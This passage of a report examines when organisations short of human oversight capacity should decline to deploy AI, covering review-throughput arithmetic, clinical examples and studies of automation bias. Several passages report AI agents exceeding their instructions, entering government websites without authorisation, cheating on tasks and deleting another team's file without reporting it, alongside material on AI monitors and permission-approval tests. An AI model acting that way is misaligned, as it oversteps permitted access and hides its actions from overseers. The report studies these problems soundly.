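# When an Organisation Without Enough Oversight Capacity Should Decline to Deploy AI

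## The decision not to deploy and what oversight involves

A decision not to deploy is an organisation's choice to keep an available AI system out of use, for now or for good. One reason is a shortage of people who can check the system's work, notice when it fails and stop it. A small clinic faces this decision when a supplier offers it a tool that reads chest X-rays and nobody on its staff could tell a good reading from a bad one. A frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, faces it when a finished model falls short on safety. OpenAI faced it in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

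### Terms

An adopter is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether it built the system or bought it. The EU's AI Act uses a similar term, "deployer", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as any person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for private use. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A hospital that buys a triage tool is only a deployer, while a bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer and has no vendor to share the checking with.

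Deployment means putting an AI system into use where its outputs or actions affect real people or operations. This usually includes a lab's internal use of its own model, since an AI agent with access to company computers can do damage before any customer uses the model. Testing a tool on last year's records does not count as deployment.

Abstention is a decision not to deploy a system, for now or for good. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) distinguish non-development, when an organisation decides not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, when it stops building or using one. They reviewed academic and other literature and sorted the reasons into six groups, including ethical concerns, legal concerns and resource constraints. Their taxonomy has no separate entry for oversight. The closest entries are a lack of expertise to maintain the system, the cost of maintaining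 it, and an inability to run an evaluation or a pilot. But an organisation can be able to keep a system running without being able to tell whether its outputs are right. Chappidi and Singh treat abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself, since it can stop a system that does not work or lacks resources, but also a well-designed one that would have helped people.

Oversight is the work of checking a system's outputs, detecting failures, correcting them and stopping the system when needed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately by picking people, training them and giving them a place in its structure. They judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a person who signs off every output may not reduce harm at all. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The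 Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call oversight "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently, perhaps because they lack time, expertise, evidence or authority.

As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it, so merely having a human present does not satisfy the article. Overseers must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking.

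An adopter is under-resourced when it has less oversight capacity than the system in question requires. Oversight capacity is the qualified staff time, tools and authority that an organisation has for oversight. An organisation can therefore be under-resourced for one system but not for another, and its size alone is a poor guide. Suppose the clinic has a nurse manager with three spare hours a week. That is plenty for software that drafts appointment reminders, because the manager can read a sample of them and a phone call usually fixes a wrong one. For the X-ray tool, three hours are almost useless, and thirty would be no better, because the manager cannot read the films.

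A rich lab can also lack oversight capacity, because hiring more people is not enough when the methods they would need do not exist yet. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The company had just disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, sometimes by entering government websites without authorisation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that AI companies do not yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems.

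In interviews for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, people who work on special educational needs described schools and local authorities as "resource-starved". Staff learned about AI in an ad hoc way, and one consultant complained that a new model could disrupt an AI policy a week after someone wrote it. Interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they show that organisations often lack time and know-how as much as money.

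### The tasks of oversight and who does them

Oversight consists of five tasks: local validation, review of outputs, monitoring for decline in performance, handling incidents and appeals, and stopping the system. These tasks happen on different timescales. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of aggregate results over days or weeks, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

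Local validation means testing a system on the adopter's own data and in its own workflow before relying on it. A tool that did well on one population may do badly on another. In 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a clinician-led group that includes industry, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which gives the example of a tool developed on mostly younger, healthy patients and then used on older ones. In a large hospital, a data team usually does this testing with the clinicians who will use the tool, but a small hospital may have nobody to do it. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, note that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that smaller hospitals are more likely to buy off-the-shelf tools and trust the vendor's assurances. They report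 that even among hospitals that use AI, only 61% had validated accuracy locally. They also question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat work that one authority could do once, much as state agencies license doctors, though no such agency exists for AI.

Where laws and regulators are weak, the buyer's own conditions may be the only check before deployment. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic AI agents in sub-Saharan Africa, recommends that health administrators demand documented evidence before deploying an agent that it has been validated on locally representative patients, that a human can override it, and that there is a way to tell patients about it.

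Whoever uses the system is responsible for reviewing its outputs. Gaube and colleagues discuss a radiology case in which an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans, and the radiologist who reads the scan decides whether to accept the mark. The radiologist is therefore both user and overseer. This arrangement is normal, but it means the user must divide their time between review and the rest of the job.

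A system that passed its tests can also get worse later as patients and data sources change and vendors send updates. Single outputs rarely reveal a slow decline, so somebody has to review results over time. In the radiology case, a senior radiologist audits past decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those the system learned from. Palmieri and colleagues think continuous monitoring may be among the most resource-intensive demands on a hospital. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI would scale it to the risk, with frequent checks on tools that inform or drive clinical decisions and periodic checks on tools for paperwork. They also want hospitals and vendors to discuss during contract negotiations who will do the monitoring.

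Handling an incident means correcting the case, finding out whether the same error affected others, and telling the people who need to know. Hospitals can use their existing patient-safety staff for this. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The AI Act counts a death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property and a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents. When a benefits claimant or rejected job applicant appeals a result they think is wrong, a caseworker needs the time and the power to decide again. Article 26 also obliges deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help to make decisions about them. People who do not know that software was involved have little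 chance of contesting its role. These legal duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

A manager or a committee normally has the authority to stop the system. In the radiology case, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the conditions in which it goes wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that organisations name who is responsible for the deployed system from end to end, and that they tie the decision to stop or roll back to concrete failure thresholds. The authority to stop the system is of little use without a fallback. If the clinic has let its contract with an outside radiologist lapse, nobody can read the films once the X-ray tool is switched off.

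An adopter can buy some of this work from vendors, which can supply dashboards and validation results, and from outside firms, which can run audits. But a vendor that checks its own product has an interest in the result, and staff who cannot judge the product will struggle to judge any check of it. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) reports from its interviews that staff could not assess vendors' claims or make sure that systems met regulatory requirements, and traces the difficulty to persistent under-resourcing as well as a lack of training.

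### The choices open to an adopter

An adopter has more options than yes and no.

- Full deployment: the adopter uses the system for every case it is meant to handle.
- Limited deployment: the adopter uses it only for as many cases, or for such low-risk cases, as it can oversee.
- Pilot: the adopter runs the system for a fixed period in order to learn something specific, such as how often staff have to correct it.
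- Waiting: the adopter abstains for now and states a reopening condition, a checkable change that would justify another look. Hiring a qualified reviewer would be one.
- Declining: the adopter abstains with no plan to return to the question.
- Withdrawal: the adopter takes a system that is already in use out of use.

For oversight purposes, a pilot on live cases is a deployment, so running one does not postpone the decision to deploy. It may need more checking per case than routine use, because nobody yet knows where the system fails. The law can treat a pilot differently. Under the AI Act, temporary "testing in real-world conditions" does not count as putting a system into service if the test meets the Act's requirements. This distinction makes little difference to a patient whose scan goes through the tool during the pilot.

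In the Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Taking a system out of service or disabling it after deployers have received it counts as "recall".

An organisation's official decision also does not fully determine what its staff do. In the study of mission-driven organisations, staff consistently used tools such as ChatGPT in their own workflows while their employers had not moved beyond the pilot phase. An organisation that declines a system and then does not check what its staff use can end up with unofficial use that nobody oversees.

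### What the decision turns on

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats deployment as a decision that an organisation should make formally. *Manage*, part of the playbook for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, includes deciding whether to go ahead with deployment, because AI may not be the right solution for a given task. In the framework itself, which it is now revising, NIST wants the decision to rest on relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits. Three quantities matter most for an adopter that doubts its capacity for oversight.

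The harm that oversight would fail to prevent depends on how many errors the system makes, what share of them reviewers miss, and how much damage each one does. An accurate system that nobody checks can do less of this harm than a poor one that is closely checked, so a lack of reviewers is not by itself a reason to decline. Most of the harm falls on people who take no part in the decision, such as a patient whose bleed is missed or a family whose benefit stops. The adopter bears some of it through legal liability. Palmieri and colleagues expect the new hospital guidance to influence what US judges regard as reasonable care, though judges may also make allowance for a hospital's limited means. In the EU, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the directive lets courts presume a defect,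 or its causal role, in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Even so, compensation arrives late and reaches only those who discover that something went wrong.

Forgone benefit is the good that the system would have done, compared with what happens without it. The clinic gives up little by declining if a radiologist already reads its films the same afternoon, but it may give up a great deal if patients wait three weeks or nobody reads the films. The adopter loses some saved labour, but the larger loss usually falls on the same patients, claimants and pupils who would have carried the risk. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* points out that organisations working with the most vulnerable communities tend to have the fewest resources. If those organisations have to abstain, the communities with the most to gain from a good system will be the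 last to get it.

Pressure from others who deploy is different because it may have nothing to do with whether the system is any good. Competitors take customers, funders ask why an agency is behind, and vendors offer discounts that expire. Chappidi and Singh cite interviews by Kawakami and colleagues with US public agencies, in which pressure from outside organisations was a critical influence on decisions about new AI tools. For a frontier lab, holding back a model also prevents less harm if a rival releases a similar one the following month. Managers, investors and staff feel this pressure first, and they are largely the people who decide whether to deploy.

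That arrangement favours deployment, at least in competitive markets. In a public agency, officials can have reason to decline too often, because they may be blamed for a machine's visible error but never hear about the claimants a faster system would have helped. NIST's remedy is to let a broad set of interested parties inform the decision. The clinic would ask patients, before it signs anything, whether they would rather have a reading that nobody on site can check or wait three weeks.

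## Estimating the oversight a system needs and the capacity available

An organisation can make a first estimate of whether it has enough oversight capacity from how many outputs the system produces, how long it takes to check one, and how many hours its reviewers have.

### The throughput constraint

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, combines the three in one inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L the reviewer time needed to check one output at the depth the organisation requires, and C the reviewer time available in the same period. Checking everything takes V × L, so proper review is possible only if

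V × L ≤ C.

The coverage ratio, C/(VL), is the reviewer time available divided by the time needed to check every output properly. Reviewers have enough time if the ratio is at least one. If it is lower, they either leave some outputs unread or hurry through all of them.

If the system produces V outputs in the period and each has a probability p of containing an error, it makes Vp errors on average. Reviewers catch a share d of these, so Vp(1−d) go undetected and the organisation's error log records only the other Vpd. When reviewers run short of time, the detection rate d falls, so undetected errors rise while logged errors fall. A manager who judges the system by that log could conclude that the system is improving when reviewers are actually missing more errors.

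Naito calls the constraint an "uncalibrated hypothesis" about institutional capacity. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, since fifty hours of work will not fit into twenty, but the constraint does not show how steeply the detection rate falls as review time shrinks. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions cut the hours an examiner gets for each application. Those examiners then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average. This supports the direction of the effect, but a clinic could not use it to estimate the size.

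L is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. Naito divides it into identifying what kind of statement an output makes, judging whether it is right, and acting on that judgement, for example by writing a reasoned rejection. A more accurate model can reduce the time spent judging, though partly because people check less when errors are rare. It does not reduce the time spent acting, which grows with the number of outputs the organisation accepts.

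Other organisations' experience is a poor substitute for timing one's own staff. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 12 groups of hospital deployments. At one US health system, researchers counted 1,804 word-level edits that clinicians made to AI-drafted notes from 200 patient visits, but did not measure how long the edits took. In a German eye department, senior doctors still reviewed the documentation, and a controlled study found no significant increase in revisions.

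### A worked example

In a hypothetical clinic, larger than the one with the X-ray tool, an AI system drafts 1,000 replies a week to patients' messages. A nurse needs 3 minutes to check each reply, and the clinic has 20 nurse hours a week for checking. The weekly load is 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, so the coverage ratio is 20/50, or 40%.

Suppose that 2% of the drafts, or 20 a week, contain an error that matters, and that nurses catch 80% of the errors in the replies they review. The table compares reviewing every reply with reviewing a random selection for 20 hours, at the full 3 minutes each, and letting the rest go out unread.

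| Per week | Full review (50 hours) | Available review (20 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Replies reviewed | 1,000 | 400 |
| Errors caught | 16 | 6.4 |
| Errors missed in reviewed replies | 4 | 1.6 |
| Errors in unread replies | 0 | 12 |
| Undetected errors in total | 4 | 13.6 |

Undetected errors more than triple, and most of them are in replies that no nurse opened. Better training for the nurses would achieve little here, because even if they caught every error in the 400 replies they read, 12 errors a week would still reach patients.

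The nurses could instead skim all 1,000 replies at 1.2 minutes each, but this is better only if they catch more than the 6.4 of 20 errors (32%) they catch in the table. Choosing which replies to read is more promising. If the nurses can pick out the riskier ones, such as those about medication, and the 400 they read contain 16 of the 20 errors, they catch 12.8 and miss 7.2.

By the same inequality, the clinic can review at most C/L replies a week, which is 400. If it keeps generating 1,000 a week and requires a nurse to check each one before it goes out, the backlog grows by 600 a week.

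### How long spare capacity lasts

An adopter that has enough reviewers today may not have enough next year. Suppose the load starts at W and grows by a fraction g each year, so that after t years it is W(1+g)^t. If capacity stays fixed at s times the starting load, the load catches up when (1+g)^t = s, which gives

t = ln(s)/ln(1+g).

Suppose the clinic hires more nurses until it has 62.5 hours a week for checking messages, 25% more than it needs. If the load then grows by 30% a year, the spare hours last ln(1.25)/ln(1.3) = 0.85 years, or about ten months. The load would grow by almost 30% a year if the number of messages rose by 20% a year and the time to check each one rose by 8%.

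Because the time until the shortfall grows only with the logarithm of s, hiring delays it less than one might expect. Doubling the nurse hours again, to 125 a week, would postpone the shortfall by only 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% would extend the original ten months to about nineteen. Naito also shows that adding the same number of reviewers every year only delays the shortfall. To prevent it, capacity has to grow each year by at least the same percentage as the load.

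The growth result has a narrower scope than the inequality. Naito applies it where errors can cause severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical check can establish that an output is correct, a person or organisation is accountable for errors, and anyone may submit material. Patent offices, courts and academic journals meet these conditions. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls the caseload and hiring may keep pace with it.

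Most adopters in this position probably resemble the hospital more than the patent office. Their load grows mainly when managers extend a tool to another department, and managers can decline to do that. The clinic's messages fall in between, since its patient list may be fixed but nothing limits how often each patient writes.

### Work that does not shrink with volume

The inequality covers only the work that each output creates, not local validation, monitoring or audits. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review from September 2026, advises health systems to assess whether they have the data-science staff for this work, including reviews of drift and recalibration (adjusting a model whose predicted risks no longer match what happens). If this work takes F hours, the condition becomes VL + F ≤ C. F hardly depends on V, so it takes up a larger share of capacity in small organisations.

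In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) at Stanford recorded how long they took to audit two models that predict a patient's risk of dying within about a year. Doctors use these predictions to decide whom to ask about their wishes for end-of-life care. The work took 344 staff hours, spread over eight to ten months, with 145 hours spent on primary care, 88 on cancer wards and 111 on general hospital medicine. The average for the three settings, 115 hours, is often mistaken for the total, as in KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*.

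Little of this time went into the clinical judgements. On average, the team spent 48 hours processing and analysing data, 24 hours asking clinicians to take part and 24 hours running a scheme that rewarded them with chocolate. Answering the questions and recording the answers took about 9 hours. The number of patients that clinicians had to assess depended on how common the outcome was and how precise the team wanted to be. It was 176 in primary care, 66 in hospital medicine and 19 on the cancer wards. A small hospital that wanted the same precision would need the same numbers.

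Lu and colleagues estimate that repeating the audit would take about 75 hours, because 40 of the original 115 hours went into rewriting code and slides. A yearly audit would average roughly an hour and a half a week. That would add 3% to the invented clinic's 50-hour weekly load, but 29% to the load of a practice with 100 replies a week.

The audit found that, on the cancer wards, one of the models flagged none of the 13 men in one Hispanic subgroup whom doctors considered likely to die within the year. Reviewers checking single outputs would probably have missed this.

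Newer figures cover less of the work, and none of them replaces Stanford's count of hours. Wang and Wang cite a 2026 review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported implementation costs and 57% reported operating costs. In three Taiwanese hospitals, a system that drafts nursing handovers cost between US$1,871 and US$2,464 a month to run, but the study did not directly measure the work of monitoring it. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* (2026) puts the cost of an intensive-care prediction system at about US$890 per admission, an assumption supplied by the developer. Wang and Wang give no cost estimate that another hospital could adopt unchanged.

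An organisation that skips the fixed work may not notice when a system gets worse. At the University of Pennsylvania, KFF Health News reports, a routine check found that a similar mortality model had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic. It had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one. At UW Health in Wisconsin, monitoring caught a fall in the accuracy of diagnosis coding from 79% to 35% after somebody changed a template in an AI note-taking tool, according to Wang and Wang. Staff then had to redesign the template and retrain users, so an adopter that budgets hours only for monitoring will not have enough to fix the problems it finds.

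### Which hours count as capacity

An organisation will overstate C if it adds up the working hours of everyone qualified to review, because those people already spend some of that time on other work. In the interviews reported in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), the most common complaint was a lack of allocated time and resources. Some radiologists had time for AI work in their job plans, while one did it voluntarily, without pay or recognised hours. An adopter should count such a person's contribution as zero, because it stops whenever the ward gets busy.

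Often nobody is responsible for monitoring. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, another interview study from 2025, found that most of the institutions it covered monitored their models by ad hoc methods. A clinical informatics specialist at a major academic medical centre recalled that about five years earlier nobody there had monitored anything, and that their first rule was to check at least once a year. If a well-staffed teaching hospital started with no monitoring, a smaller adopter should probably assume that its own capacity is close to nothing until it can name who will do the monitoring and how many hours they have for it.

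### How the choice of system changes the load

Two products that do the same job can need very different amounts of checking. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, from 2025, compares heart monitors that sit under the skin and send alerts to a clinic. For 600 patients, the device with AI filtering produced 2,110 alerts a year that required no action, against an average of 5,078 for devices without it. Projected staff time was 397 hours a year instead of 956. A buyer would also want to know whether the device with fewer alerts misses real events.

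Accuracy scores are a poor guide to this difference. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a study led by the company Scale AI, tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and a percentage for its confidence. Under the study's oversight rule, the organisation accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

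R = c·a + (1−c)·h,

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, which newer models have since overtaken, were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, so clinicians reviewed fewer answers that were already correct. Over 1,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews, or 16 more hours of work if each review takes ten minutes.

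These percentages depend heavily on the accuracy target and on how accurate the reviewing clinicians are. Chatrath and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that clinicians correctly resolve 90% of the cases they review. GPT-5.4's threshold meets the target only if the true figure is at least 80.5%, while Sonnet 5's still meets it at 67.7%. The target is also low, since it allows almost one wrong answer in four. At a target of 85%, every agent needed review of more than 90% of cases, which removed almost all the saving in labour. Comparisons at a single target can also mislead, because some agents use only a few confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and it met the requirement only when every case was reviewed.

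An adopter that wants to sort cases this way has to test the confidence scores on its own work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that language models frequently misstate their confidence. They also point out that software can often check code, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. The same agent can therefore take much less work to oversee in one department than in another.

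Agents that carry out long tasks raise L further, because the final output may not show what went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs and used an AI model to annotate them. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and its visible symptom appeared much later. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. A reviewer could in principle find that evidence in the log, but reading a log takes far longer than reading a result.

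Some agents also cheat, meaning they appear to complete a task without doing it properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often this happened across 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using and filed no report. Because these rates come from tests built to measure cheating, they are not error rates in ordinary use, and an adopter should not enter them as p. They are still a reason to budget more checking time for some models than for others.

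Even the richest adopters cannot read everything their agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. People review about 0.0001% or less of all agent activity. Whether that is enough depends on how many bad transcripts the monitors fail to flag, which cannot be worked out from the number of human reviews. Naito objects that an AI checker can also be wrong, so somebody has to check it too. That work belongs in F, though it can be much less than reading every transcript.

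### Whether a general threshold exists

Nobody in this literature has established a general coverage ratio below which an adopter should decline to deploy. Naito does not propose one, and Chatrath and colleagues leave the reliability target to each organisation. Wang and Wang suggest a framework for deciding when a hospital should pilot, scale, modify, share or stop a system, but say it contains no validated thresholds.

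Requiring a ratio of one would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. An organisation can safely send appointment reminders while reading only one in twenty. The hypothetical clinic still misses four errors a week under full review, which may be too many if one of them doubles a patient's dose of a blood thinner.

Naito would have each institution set its own workload limit from its own records. For each type of task, the institution plots daily workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and decisions it later reversed, and keeps the workload safely below the point where errors begin to rise. Because a first-time adopter has no such records and an experienced one has records only of the errors it discovered, Naito adds periodic audits in which staff plant known errors among the outputs and count how many the reviewers find.

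## Checking whether human reviewers catch the errors

Reviewers who have time to check every output can still miss errors. The calculation for the clinic with 1,000 AI-drafted replies a week was based on the assumption that nurses catch 80% of the errors in the replies they read. In several experiments, people caught less than 40% of the errors.

### Deferring to a wrong answer

Automation bias begins when a person is given an answer and stops looking for their own evidence. As a result, a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer.

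*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was very large. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped considerably, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the figures do not apply directly to a working clinic.

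Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The gap was presumably larger on the three cases with errors, because the scores also include three cases with sound advice. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

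Physicians can also be misled when they do check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then read an AI system's answer, judge whether its cited sources supported it, and answer again. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer 92% of the time if they thought no citation supported the AI, and only 35% of the time if they thought at least one did. The 35% figure comes from just 23 decisions. Still, opening and weighing the evidence, as an employer would ask a reviewer to do, led these physicians away from the right answer.

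### Vigilance, time and skill

At the clinic's assumed error rate of 2%, a nurse reads 49 sound drafts for every faulty one, so checking starts to look like wasted effort. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice in medical consultations, points out that as a model becomes more accurate, its remaining errors can become more likely to go unnoticed.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of oversight on 36 programmers. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent, and in two of them the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks did not reveal. The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at four or five out of five. An organisation therefore learns little about whether reviewers have caught the errors by asking them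 if they are sure.

The programmers' vigilance also faded quickly. When a hidden defect came directly after a visible failure, they found it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they found it in 1 of 11. Six people produced those 11 cases, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it fits with one interviewee telling the researchers that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". A reviewer who sees a real error once a fortnight gets few such reminders to stay alert.

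Time pressure also lowers detection, because a hurried reviewer searches less and approving is usually quicker than writing a reasoned objection. Naito cites a study of patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after a promotion, and who then searched less and granted weaker patents. Automation bias cannot explain the change, because the examiners had no machine recommendations to follow. The study is therefore evidence about workload, not AI, though a promotion changes more than an examiner's hours.

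Loss of skill takes longer. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the mechanism as one of the "ironies of automation", in which the machine takes over the routine work that people need to do to learn and keep the skills for stepping in when it fails. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues now generates all their code with AI and said their coding skills were getting rusty. In the experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If detection depends on skill in the underlying work, an organisation that lets this skill lapse should expect its reviewers to catch fewer errors. None of these experiments ran long enough to measure that decline.

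### Approving the actions of AI agents

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or send a message. A user may get hundreds of these requests, nearly all harmless, and approving them becomes a habit. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish something.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests probably deserve approval, so this rate doesn't show whether users catch the dangerous ones. The company therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers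 had less to lose than real developers because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic used the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Neither fact easily explains why the rate fell within a session.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found better but still imperfect supervision among people from outside the software industry. They oversaw a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people whose approval was required for every action let through 40% of those seven. Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. But 35% let it read their private messages. The sessions averaged about 11 minutes, too short for the kind of fatigue in Anthropic's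 study to build up.

According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users tend to stop approving each action and interrupt more often when something looks wrong. This is a more sensible use of their attention, but it doesn't catch errors that look correct.

### Whether a reviewer improves the result

Organisations usually add a reviewer because they assume that a person and an AI system together will do better than the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

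The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better, but adding a person to a more accurate AI made the results worse than the AI's own. In one set of experiments, people who were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews worked with an AI that was 73% accurate, and together they reached 69%. In a bird classification task where the AI was also 73% accurate, people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

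Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. How people and AI work together also seems to matter. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with an AI interactively, even on items the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, the teams gained nothing in the cases the AI got wrong. A nurse who approves finished drafts is closer to that second arrangement.

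An organisation that buys a tool because it lacks expertise is likely to have reviewers who are worse than the tool at the task, and such reviewers are the least able to improve on it. However, the pooled figures measure average performance, so a reviewer who makes the average slightly worse may still be worth having if they catch the rare error that would kill someone.

### Green's argument

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, drew a harsher conclusion from earlier evidence of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies themselves cause harm, because they make faulty or controversial systems look safe enough to adopt. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the caseworker who signs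 off each decision. When a decision goes wrong, the caseworker can take the blame instead of the vendor or the officials who chose the system. Naito uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for a given decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review both claims.

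Even if nobody effectively checks the system, people may be better off with it if it makes fewer errors than the staff who did the work before. Naito replies that the number of serious failures is what matters in high-stakes work, and that this number can rise if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. This reply is weaker for a clinic with a stable patient list. But Green's complaint about legitimacy still applies there, because a clinic that takes this view should defend the tool as one that runs unchecked, and patients may judge it differently when it is described that way.

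### Ways to raise the detection rate

The share of errors that reviewers catch varies widely, both between experiments and within them, and an organisation controls some of the conditions that affect it. Green's premise is therefore too strong if it means that people can never supervise AI.

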